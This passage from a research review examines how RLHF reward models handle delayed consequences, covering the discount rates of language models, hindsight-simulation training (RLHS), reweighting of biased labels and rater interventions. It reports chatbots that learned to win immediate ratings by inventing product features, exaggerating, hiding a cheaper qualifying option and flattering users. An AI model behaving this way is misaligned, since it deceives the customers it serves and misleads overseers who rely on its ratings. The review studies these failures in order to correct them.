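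DeepSeek's answers imply far higher discount rates than any that Fish and colleagues found. Switching at question 7 means choosing an earlier 15 cents over a later 20 cents, but choosing the later 20 cents over an earlier 14. Three weeks of extra delay would then reduce the payment's value by 25% to 30%, equivalent to a continuously compounded rate of about 500% to 620% a year. Switching at question 5 implies a rate of about 280% to 390%.

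Part of this difference comes from the amounts on offer. The smallest step in the list is one cent out of 20, equivalent to a rate of about 89% a year. Models with rates of 3.8% and 11.4% would both switch at question 2, so their answers would not reveal the difference. The test that Fish and colleagues used, by contrast, cannot measure high rates. A chooser with k = 0.05 per month would need $130 after six months, $160 after a year and $400 after five years to give up $100 now, but the largest amounts on offer were $115, $120 and $250. That chooser would almost always take the $100, and the best-fitting rate could not go above 20%, the highest that Fish and colleagues considered.

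The stakes in these five studies ranged from 20 cents to half a million dollars. People discount small sums faster than large ones, and a model that has learned to imitate them could do the same. The studies can't show whether it does, because the models and the questions changed along with the stakes.

The task may matter even more. A model choosing on a user's behalf may give sound financial advice, and rates of 3.8% to 11.4% look like ordinary interest rates. A model that treats the question as being about typical human behaviour may give an impatient answer. Results from the 27-question test fall between the two. If its k is per day, as is usual for that test, a model three to eight times more patient than people would value $100 in six months at about $56 to $77. People would value it at about $30, and the models Fish and colleagues tested would value it at $94 to $98.

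Asking the model to reason first also affects its answers, but the effect was not uniform in the four- and eight-billion-parameter models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied. Mazyaki and colleagues required a bare number, while Fish and colleagues asked for reasons. Differences in the use of reasoning also led two studies of four-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to quite different conclusions. Tak and colleagues switched reasoning on and found that longer delays needed less compensation, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues mainly used a version without a reasoning mode.

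The studies agree that a model's implied discount rate depends on the question and how it is asked. The figures are most useful for comparing models on the same test, and Fish and colleagues leave open how far their interest rates apply in other settings. Testing a reward model would also change the task, because a reward model scores advice instead of making its own choices.

### Whether preference training is the cause

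Even a clear discount curve in a reward model wouldn't show that the model had learned it from raters. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that returns a score. The pretraining text includes many people's opinions about waiting, and DeepSeek's answer suggests that the text also includes accounts of discounting experiments. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences resemble one another. They hypothesize that overlapping pretraining data is a driving factor, but did not test this.

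In tests by Fish and colleagues, the discount rate was 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3% for the later Claude 4.5 Opus, but it rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Developers may change the pretraining data, network size and preference training between versions. Any of these could change the rate, so comparing successive commercial models doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

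A tester could first measure discounting in the language model before preference training. The model has no scores at that stage, but it assigns a probability to each reply, so the tester can look for the amount at which "take the money now" and "wait" are equally likely. If this gives k = 0.04 per month and the finished reward model has k = 0.05, most of the discounting would have been present before raters labeled anything. Wording needs particular care in this test, since a reply can be improbable just because it uses unusual words.

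A before-and-after comparison still doesn't show which labels caused a change. Raters who generally like cautious answers could raise the score of "wait" without ever judging a question about delay. To find out, a developer could train several reward models from the same pretrained network:

- one on all the raters' labels
- one on the same data without any pairs that involve a delay
- two on the full set of pairs, but with the labels for delayed rewards replaced by those of simulated raters with k = 0 and k = 0.2 per month

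If the last two models reproduce their simulated raters' curves, preference labels can determine a reward model's discounting, and the test can detect it. If they don't, a missing pattern in the first model would mean little. Comparing the first two models shows how much the real labels about delay contributed. The developer should repeat each training run several times, because even runs on the same data can give slightly different curves.

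The raters' own choices would provide another check. The developer could ask each rater questions about money, repeating some word for word, and use the answers to divide the raters into a more patient half and a less patient half. Both halves would label the same pairs of replies, and the developer would train a separate reward model on each half's labels. Both models would start from the same network, so pretraining couldn't explain a difference between their discount curves. But the two groups might also differ in age or income, so patience might not be the only cause of the difference.

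Direct preference optimisation makes it easier to separate the effect of preference training from what the model already favoured. Its implicit scores measure change from the earlier copy of the model, so that copy's own leaning towards one reply largely drops out. For example, suppose the earlier copy was four times as likely to say "wait" as "take the money", and the trained model is only twice as likely. A test of the trained model's choices would show a preference for waiting, but the implicit scores would show that preference training had moved it towards the immediate payment.

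When the reward model is separate, the policy's choices may be better evidence of its scores. The harder training pushes the policy towards high scores, the closer its switching amount should come to the amount at which the reward model's gap is zero. The policy's percentages would become more extreme, but its switching amounts at different delays would still follow the reward model's discount curve. A developer with both models could check this by comparing their switching amounts. Most outside researchers can test only the finished policy, and they don't know how much of its earlier preferences survived training.

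## Judging before the consequences are known

Raters who value future outcomes as much as immediate ones can still lead a reward model to favour answers that later disappoint people. This happens when they judge an answer before its consequences are known and believe its claims about them.

Suppose a rater is comparing responses to the student with homework due tomorrow and an exam in three weeks. The rater values a free evening for the student at 3 points and doesn't discount exam marks for delay. Reading the full solution would leave the evening free and improve the exam result by 2 points, while working from the hints would improve it by 9. A rater who knew this would value the solution at 3 + 2 = 5 points and the hints at 9, and with b = 1 would pick the hints 98% of the time.

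Suppose the full solution ends with a false claim that reading it is as good as doing the work. A rater who believes this expects 3 + 9 = 12 points from the solution and picks it 95% of the time, even without discounting anything.

The reward model learns from such labels to score the assurance highly, and the policy learns to write more like it. The policy can then raise its score by raising raters' expectations further, which it could not do if raters merely overrated every full solution by a fixed amount. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The resulting policy exaggerates or invents good points and leaves out bad ones. The paper's remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, is to show raters simulated consequences before they judge.

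### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide events into a conversation, which ends at step k, and the period afterwards, when the user acts. The user's utility in that second period is

U = γ^k × r(k) + γ^(k+1) × r(k+1) + … + γ^(k+N) × r(k+N),

where r(t) is the reward at step t and N is large enough for the consequences to arrive. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, but there are two ways to estimate it:

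- The foresight value is the average of U given what the user believes about the world after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the average of U given what a world model predicts. A world model is a model of how things stand and how they will change.

The foresight and hindsight values use the same rewards and the same γ, and differ only in whose beliefs about the world they use. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's chatbot falsely claims that a 4K set qualifies. The claim raises the foresight value because the customer now expects an 8K picture, but it doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model predicts the resolution without using the claim as input. The claim can still affect which set the customer buys, and the hindsight value should reflect that purchase.

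The procedure for collecting feedback is:

1. Draw a situation, including a user with some preferences and some initial information.
2. Have the policy produce its reply.
3. Let the user, real or simulated, act on the reply.
4. Run the world model forward to simulate what follows.
5. Show the evaluator the conversation and the simulated consequences, and ask for a judgement.
6. Store the judgement as training data.

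The later stages of training stay the same. A developer can fit a reward model to these judgements or use them for direct preference optimisation.

### How far ahead to simulate

A simulation has to stop somewhere, so Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the missing remainder can matter. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, stopping after N steps changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

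e = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

Let D be the difference an evaluator would find by watching forever. An evaluator who follows the logistic choice rule prefers the first outcome with probability between logistic(b(D − e)) and logistic(b(D + e)). As N grows, e shrinks towards zero and the evaluator's choices approach those of someone who watches forever. Liang and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0.

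The necessary length depends heavily on patience, measured by the discount factor γ. Suppose each step is a day and rewards range from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.9, e is 18 points at N = 0, about 2 points after three weeks and about 0.09 points after 50 days. With γ = 0.99, e takes just over two years to fall to 0.09 points.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards, logistic choices and exponential discounting with γ below 1. It concerns how long the evaluator watches, not how accurate the simulation is.

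There is no comparable limit for a hyperbolic discounter, because the total discounted reward can be infinite unless the episode ends. Under the β, δ function, however, the remainder still vanishes as N grows.

### Training on simulated shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about purchases, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features, but the customer had to ask about them. Every customer required one feature, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price.

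Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world model. It consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided whether to buy anything, and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. Under immediate feedback, it made this judgement before it received any more information about the purchase. Under partial hindsight, it was first told whether the chosen item met the requirement. Each task produced 10,000 such comparisons for training.

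The researchers then measured what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid. For example, if the requirement is 8K resolution and the two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. This measure involves no delay, so impatience can't explain a low score.

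The table gives results for the shopping task with Llama-2-7B, a smaller Meta model, as the policy. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on a separate reward model's scores. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
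| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the policy's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbots trained on immediate feedback earned almost perfect ratings while leaving customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. One chatbot told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the shop's data didn't specify its resolution. The version trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set. Hindsight training removed the worst behaviour but didn't produce excellent advice, since a utility of 0.18 is still far from the maximum of 1.

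Under immediate feedback, the policy trained with PPO and a separate reward model did significantly worse than the one trained with DPO. PPO also lets the policy try new replies during training, which may give it more chances to find ones that the reward model overrates, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The effects also extended beyond shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the original Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44 on questions designed to detect invented facts. The average was 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping and 0.50 after hindsight training.

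All these labels came from a language model, so Liang and colleagues checked them by asking 30 people about each of ten scenarios from the training data. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging, but they are consistent with a true match rate as low as about 69%. The majority preference also doesn't show how many of the 30 disagreed.

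### The study with 200 people

The stronger evidence comes from people who used the finished chatbots. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios. In every scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight.

Participants saw a list of items with hidden features and received a requirement. They could ask about the feature or the price, and the researchers had generated the replies in advance. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The last row shows the share who regretted their purchase.

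| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. The difference of 0.05 is about a third of its standard error, so a developer relying on these ratings would see no reason to prefer either chatbot. Yet one chatbot left its users better off than if they had bought nothing, while the other left them worse off. Among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases. The researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

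The second ratings fell by more than a point for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and hardly changed for the other. Some drop is unsurprising, since people had just learned that they had bought the wrong thing. The gap in true utility is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how disappointed people felt.

The purchases were imaginary, and half of the participants finished within five minutes, so the "hindsight" came almost immediately. The study therefore tests foresight error well, because participants gained information while almost no time passed, but it is a poor test of how people feel weeks after a real purchase. Both chatbots were trained with direct preference optimisation, so the study did not involve a separate reward model. It also used only ten scenarios with fixed replies, which makes the results less certain for other conversations than the number of participants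 suggests.

### Better forecasts do not settle the weights

A rater can know every consequence and still give conflicting judgements. Suppose the rater of the student's homework is present-biased, with β = 0.4 and δ close to 1, and knows exactly what each answer would do for the exam. If asked tonight, the rater picks the full solution, which is worth 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 points, over the hints, which are worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. If asked a month ahead, the rater picks the hints, because β also discounts the 3 points from that evening. The solution is worth only 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, while the hints are still worth 3.6.

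Hindsight simulation can supply the 2 and the 9 in this calculation, but not the right value of β. This problem doesn't arise in Liang and colleagues' definition of utility, which uses a single γ for all dates, or in their shopping tasks, where nobody has to give up something now for a benefit later.

The wording of the simulation could change how a rater weighs immediate and delayed outcomes without the developer noticing. One version might tell the rater, "In three weeks, the student will get this mark." Another might say, "Three weeks have passed, and the student got this mark." Both give the same exam result, but in the second the free evening is also in the past. A rater who counts past events equally would value the solution at 5 points and the hints at 9, and would switch to the hints. The developer might attribute the switch to better information, when the change of date caused it.

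Simulation has an advantage over waiting here because it lets a developer present the mark as a forecast without changing the date, as in the earlier test for foresight error. The developer could also present the same mark as a past event to see whether the change of date alters the judgement.

### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model does limited harm because its errors don't depend on the policy's output. If the simulator wrongly represents a television as having 8K resolution, the chatbot can't make that error larger by praising the picture. The results in the table offer some support, since true utility was 0.12 when the policy's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, not much below the 0.18 obtained with the 70B model.

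The argument is weaker for homework, because the student's exam result depends on the chatbot's answer, while a television's resolution does not. The simulator has to read a set of hints to predict how much a student will learn from them. A policy could then learn to write hints that the simulator overrates, just as it could learn to write assurances that people overrate.

A simulator's errors can still do damage even if they don't depend on how a response is worded. If a simulator always predicts that full solutions prepare students as well as hints do, raters will favour solutions, and the reward model will learn to do the same. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when causes and effects unfold in many stages over a long period.

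An accurate simulation can also reward a chatbot for hiding the better option if it provides only partial hindsight, meaning that it shows what happened after the customer's choice but not what would have happened after a different one. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $950 one and claimed that no other model qualified. The customer would later learn that the racks did adjust and have no reason to complain. Full information about every option, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, would expose the false claim, but it is harder to obtain outside a simulated shop.

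### Good advice with bad results

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time. For example, a doctor may recommend the safer of two treatments, and the patient may still die. A rater who sees only the result may give the recommendation a lower rating.

Luck creates a related problem even for raters who value each outcome correctly. Suppose one answer recommends an investment that gains $10 nine times in ten and loses $500 the tenth time, while another recommends leaving the money alone. The investment loses $41 on average. If each rater sees one simulated outcome and chooses by the logistic rule with b = 0.1 per dollar, a rater who sees the gain picks the investment 73% of the time, and one who sees the loss almost never does. The investment gets about 66% of the labels, so the reward model would score the worse advice higher.

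The hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes, so it would count the rare $500 loss in full. A paired comparison loses this information because it records only which outcome was better, not by how much. A developer could instead show each rater all the simulated outcomes and how often each occurs. A rater who weighed the average loss of $41 would pick the investment only about 2% of the time. This display would also reduce outcome bias, since it shows what a careful adviser could have known beforehand.

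Luck played little part in the shopping experiments, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Luck would matter more in advice about health, careers or money, where consequences also take longer to appear.

### Asking for a different goal

Raters can also give a different answer because they are asked a different question. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied what happens when people ask a chatbot to settle personal questions for them. They call a reply oracular if it supplies the interpretation, the decision or the script. If a user asks whether to do a PhD, a chatbot giving an oracular reply tells them whether to do one, while a chatbot giving a less directive reply might offer facts about PhD programmes or encourage them to think it over.

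Cheng and colleagues trained four open models by direct preference optimisation to be less directive. They then had 198 crowdworkers compare these models' replies with the original models' more directive ones. By default, raters chose the less directive reply 46% of the time. When told to imagine wanting to reason for themselves, they chose it 53% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues describe the default choice as an immediate preference, and see the result as part of a wider problem in which developers optimise for immediate reward without considering long-term effects. The comparison doesn't test that reading directly, because the instruction changed the rater's goal but not the delay. Someone may prefer one meal and say another would be better for losing weight, without being inconsistent about time. To test for an effect of delay, researchers would have to keep the goal fixed and change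 the dates, as with the student's homework.

The rise of seven percentage points is also modest, given that the instruction nearly describes what the less directive models were trained to do. Raters still chose the directive reply almost half the time. Some may have found that a clear opinion helped them think, and others may have judged the replies on general quality.

Cheng and colleagues also scored the replies with ArmoRM, a published reward model. The models that became least directive scored lowest. They asked more clarifying questions, which Cheng and colleagues think made their replies seem less immediately helpful. This is rare evidence from a standalone reward model, and it fits the concern that reward models favour quick answers. But the additional training may also have made the replies worse in other ways, and the test did not vary when the benefits would arrive.

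A request can leave out the user's goal, just as it can leave out dates. Cheng and colleagues found that models gave fewer directive replies when the prompt said that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, and more when it said that the user wanted a fast answer. When the models had to infer the goal, three commercial models inferred that the user wanted a fast answer in 49% to 58% of cases, compared with 0% to 8% for the open models. A reward model that can't identify the user's goal would have to average over the possible goals, as it does over unstated delays.

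### Collecting judgements over weeks

Developers could wait for the consequences instead of simulating them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users who opted in would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate models and later, if the measures proved valid, to train them.

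In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly flattering. Anderson and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawals of such updates as one sign that optimising for short-term approval can undermine trust. The episode is weaker evidence about delayed judgement, because some users may have disliked the flattery as soon as they read it, and better immediate ratings would then have caught the problem. Showing that time or experience mattered would require early and late ratings of the same replies. Anderson and colleagues also note that users complained again when a later assistant seemed cold, so complaints alone don't show what serves people in the long run.

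Their proposal contains no new data, but it does set out three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Raters could score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty.
- A model could learn to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first part, and its predictions could serve as early rewards.
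- Raters could compare whole histories by how they ended, for example by how much regret the user felt.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply on a given evening, but if it is repeated for weeks, the user may put off looking honestly at the situation. Ratings of single replies would not penalise that delay.

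The second signal resembles V(end), the value of a state at the end of a clip, except that a model would learn it from real outcomes rather than a rater's expectations. Anderson and colleagues suggest potential-based shaping to supply early rewards without changing which behaviour is best. It adds points when a conversation reaches a promising state and takes them back later. As in the gym example, the adjustments cancel only for a planner with the matching discount factor.

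Delayed outcomes are also noisy. An exam mark depends on sleep, teaching and luck as well as one evening's homework help. If hints raised marks by three points on average, and students' marks had a standard deviation of 15, a study would need about 400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, by comparison, produced a label every few seconds. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups would be sparse, possibly biased and likely to raise privacy concerns. They reply that companies already optimise for substitutes such as engagement, and that doing so can affect people's lives without anyone checking the effects.

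Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected actual repeated ratings in the two-week study where trust in chatbot replies tended to fall. Their browser extension asked for a first rating after a conversation on one of nine topics, such as travel or homework. It then checked the user's emails for the same topic and asked for a second rating when more than half of the distinct words in the email and the conversation overlapped. For example, a booking confirmation might trigger a question about earlier travel advice. The email served only as a reminder, since it didn't prove that the user had followed the advice.

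This method captured 182 conversations but collected second ratings for only 71, and the other 61% may have differed from these. Ratings of some qualities moved in both directions. Relevance, for example, fell in 36 cases and rose in 18. One participant raised a rating after reading several research papers on the subject. Another said the repeated questions had made them more aware of the chatbot's tendency to agree with them, so the follow-up itself may have changed some judgements. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, and they leave open which of two conflicting ratings is correct.

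Larger studies have followed people for weeks but haven't collected later judgments of particular answers, which a reward model would need to learn from comparisons. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list controlled trials, lasting between three and 12 weeks, that tracked outcomes such as loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. Such trials can show that one kind of chatbot affects people differently from another. Mitchell and colleagues call for long-running datasets and for training methods that use them, but warn that participants drop out and that those who stay may behave differently because they know researchers are recording them.

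Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people to assess a longer period of AI use. The participants let a program analyse their past conversations, some dating back to December 2022. After seeing a summary, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount and four said they used it too little. The most common plan, mentioned by 19 people, was to rely on it less for judgements and decisions. These people were assessing a habit, though, so a developer would have to work out which replies had contributed to it before using their answers to label individual replies.

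Long exposure can also change the raters. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people used a chatbot that flattered them, contradicted them or did neither. Users asked the chatbot to interpret, judge, decide or write something for them in 5.4% of messages in the flattering group, 5.5% in the contradicting group and 4.4% in the neutral group. The share in the flattering group rose significantly over the three weeks. A rating collected at the end of such a period would come from someone whose habits the chatbot had already helped shape.

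## Correcting the labels, the choice model or the trained system

Showing raters simulated consequences can improve their forecasts, but a present-biased rater may still favour the earlier outcome. To reduce that bias, a developer can give suspect labels less weight, change how raters judge, include the bias in the formula that links choices to scores, or alter the trained system.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

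The standard choice rule uses the same rationality parameter, b, for every label. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own b, so that labels likely to reflect a cognitive bias have less influence on the reward model. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that bias influenced the rater's choice. Then

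b = logistic(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which b equals 0.5, and k sets how steeply b changes around θ. Here, k is not a discount rate. In the larger of the two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a label with D = 0.3 had a b of 0.95 and a label with D = 0.5 had a b of 0.05.

The judge assesses the rater's chosen answer as well as the question. A question may mislead most people, but a rater who avoids the error still provides a useful label. In a test on the smaller dataset, the trained policy chose the correct answer 9.4% of the time when b depended on the question alone, no better than the 9.9% with no adjustment. When b depended on the chosen answer, the policy was correct 54.6% of the time.

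The smaller dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, none of which involves delay. The larger one comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues wrote templates for 30 biases, including hyperbolic discounting, and had GPT-4o fill them in to produce 30,000 tests. Horter and colleagues used all 30 biases except stereotyping.

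They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated the raters. In the main experiment, three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a policy. The table shows how often the policy chose the correct answer on the larger dataset.

| Biased labels for each correct one | b fixed at 1 | b adjusted for bias |
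|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model scored 42.4% before this training. With b fixed at 1, the policy learned the simulated raters' errors almost perfectly. Other fixed values of b did no better, since a shared b only rescales the scores. Random values didn't help either, since they were unrelated to which labels were biased.

The adjustment clearly reduced the damage, but with five biased labels for each correct one, the policy did little better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two options. On the smaller dataset it scored 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% without the adjustment. That score was 8.3 percentage points above the untrained model's, but with only 21 test questions the gain was not statistically significant.

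### When three labels outvote one

The fall from 82.7% to 53.5% raises the question of how far b must drop before a minority of labels can prevail. The following calculation is an illustration, not part of the study. Suppose three raters pick the full solution to the student's homework and one picks the hints. Let g be the score of the hints minus the score of the solution, let b_h apply to the label for the hints, and let b_s apply to each label for the solution. The training penalty for these four labels is

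L(g) = −log logistic(b_h × g) − 3 log logistic(−b_s × g).

At g = 0, the slope of this curve is (3b_s − b_h)/2. The curve has a single lowest point, and it lies at a positive g only if the slope at zero is negative. The hints therefore score higher only if

b_h > 3b_s.

With m labels for the solution and one for the hints, b_h must be more than m times b_s. The table uses b_h = 1 and shows the value of g that minimises the penalty.

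| b for each label favouring the solution | Fitted lead of the hints |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 |

Halving b for the suspect labels narrows the solution's lead but doesn't reverse it. A judge's scores can produce a ratio of b values large enough to reverse it, depending on where the scores fall around θ. With k = 30 and θ = 0.40, scores of D = 0.35 for the hints label and 0.45 for the solution labels give b values of 0.82 and 0.18. Their ratio of 4.5 would overturn a majority of three to one, but not five to one. Scores of 0.10 and 0.30 give b values of about 1.00 and 0.95, so the majority keeps nearly all of its lead, even though the judge scored its labels as three times as likely to reflect bias.

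If all four raters pick the full solution, no positive value of b can rank the hints above it. Reweighting works only if some raters resisted the temptation, so it will work worst on requests where nearly everyone gives in.

The same condition makes a robustness check by Horter and colleagues less reassuring. They added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The average advantage in b that correct labels had when the judge was right remained larger than their average disadvantage when it was wrong, but the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. The researchers recalculated b but did not retrain the models. At three to one, a correct label needs more than three times the b of a biased one, so a small average advantage does not guarantee the right ranking.

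### Can the judge recognise hyperbolic discounting?

The method's success varied greatly between biases. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed b. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55%, the share rose by one point at most. Horter and colleagues chart the effect for each bias, but their main results average over all 29. Because the effects differ so much, readers can infer little about hyperbolic discounting from that average.

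Hyperbolic discounting also fits the method awkwardly. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, a model shows the bias only if it prefers a smaller, immediate reward to a larger, later one but reverses that preference when both rewards are distant.

Twenty language models from 2024 had an average score of 0.24 for hyperbolic discounting, on a scale from −1 to 1. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, had the highest score, 0.80. These scores are evidence that hyperbolic discounting occurs in language models, but they don't measure whether reweighting removes it.

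The judge in the reweighting method evaluates one comparison at a time, so it cannot detect a reversal. If a rater picks the full solution tonight, that choice doesn't show whether the rater discounts steeply at all distances or would pick the hints for next month. If the judge treats every choice of an early benefit as biased, it will reduce the weight of labels from both kinds of rater. The reward model would then favor delayed benefits more, but the developer would have overridden a consistent preference along with an inconsistent one.

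A better judge would compare the same rater's labels at two delays and lower b only when they conflict. It would still need a way to determine which label is less reliable. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples per bias with known correct answers to reverse the judge's scores on biases where it usually scored in the wrong direction. No comparable set of correct answers exists for choices such as a free evening versus a better exam mark.

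### Changing how raters judge

Instead of correcting labels afterwards, a developer can try to get raters to judge in the way the reward model's formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with people who compared clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Their targets included the summed-reward and regret models described earlier. They tried three kinds of intervention:

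- They showed people the summed reward or the regret for each clip while they compared the clips.
- They trained people to follow one of the models before asking for comparisons.
- They changed only the wording of the question.

Showing people the numbers brought their choices close to either target model, but this is mainly a proof of concept, since a developer who already knew the rewards would not need to learn them from raters. Training people also worked well, but it failed for one of the target models in a follow-up experiment where they had to apply what they had learned to a new task, perhaps because the procedure was tiring. Changing the question had smaller effects, which were statistically significant only for some target models in some settings.

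Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change which features of a clip raters considered, not how they discounted delay. The target models contain no discount for delay, and the researchers treat tasks as undiscounted unless they state otherwise. Their results are still relevant because the regret model requires raters to consider what happens after a clip ends. Training might therefore help raters look further ahead, but it would not necessarily make them weigh a delay the same way whether it starts tonight or next month.

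A version of the third intervention could address present bias. In the earlier homework example, the rater with β = 0.4 chose the full solution for homework due tonight but chose the hints when asked a month ahead. A developer could ask every rater to imagine that the homework is due next month, then use their labels for requests about tonight. This takes almost no extra work, but it assumes that raters can imagine the later evening accurately and that the judgement they make a month ahead is the one to follow.

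The researchers say that their interventions change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying rewards. That is easier to accept for a grid with fixed payoffs than for a real choice about an evening and an exam. A rater trained to give delayed benefits full weight may just be following instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a norm to a system they believed would learn from their answers. Such a rater might recommend hints to every student while still wanting the full solution for their own homework.

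### Estimating present bias and removing it

A developer can change the choice model instead of changing how raters work. The reward model would estimate an answer's immediate and later effects separately, and training would fit both estimates along with β, the weight on all later effects. After training, the developer would set β to 1 when scoring answers. The labels would still shape the two estimates, but the extra penalty on delay would no longer affect the final score.

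For example, assume that δ = 1 and b = 1 for the same rater. Let e be the value of a free evening and x the extra exam benefit from the hints. The developer doesn't know e, x or β, but has many labels for three questions.

| Question | Difference in value | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hints or full solution, with homework due tonight | βx − e | 45.0% for the hints |
| Hints or full solution, with homework due next month | β(x − e) | 83.2% for the hints |
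| Two equally instructive answers for tonight, only one of which leaves the evening free | e | 95.3% for the free evening |

Under the logistic rule, these shares correspond to differences of −0.2, 1.6 and 3 points. The third gives e = 3. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives e(1 − β) = 1.8, so β = 0.4, and the first then gives x = 7. With β set to 1, the hints tonight score 7 − 3 = 4 points higher than the full solution, although most raters chose the full solution.

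That 4 is also the difference for next month divided by β, or 1.6/0.4. Since β is positive, setting it to 1 always produces the ranking that raters gave when both benefits were distant. A developer who has those labels for a request could use them directly and would need β only to calculate the size of the difference. The estimate of β is more useful for requests that raters have judged only at short notice, but using it there assumes that a person has the same β for homework as for, say, exercise or spending.

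The size of the lead is also sensitive to errors. If 90% of the labels in the third row had favoured the free evening instead of 95.3%, the estimate of β would fall from 0.4 to 0.18 and the lead would rise from 4 points to nearly 9. That error could affect a policy trained on many kinds of request, because training would weigh the exaggerated score against scores for accuracy or clarity.

The method fails without the second row, because raters with different values of β and x can give the same labels. A rater with β = 0.4 and x = 7 and one with β = 0.8 and x = 3.5 both value the later benefit at 2.8 points tonight. With β set to 1, the hints would lead by 4 points for the first rater and by half a point for the second. This is an example of the general limit on inferring rewards from inconsistent choices. Changing β also doesn't correct a wrong forecast, since a rater who underestimates how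 much the hints would help on the exam has an x that is too low.

The hyperbolic formula has no separate term for present bias. Setting k to zero would remove all discounting, including any that the rater would defend on reflection. The developer could replace the hyperbola with an exponential curve, but would have to choose which part of the hyperbola to match. For a rater with k = 0.2 per day, three weeks of delay reduces a benefit to 19% of its value if the wait starts today, but to 63% if it starts in 30 days. If the exam benefit is worth three times the free evening, an exponential that matches the 19% figure favours the full solution, while one that matches the 63% figure favours the hints.

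### What response times add

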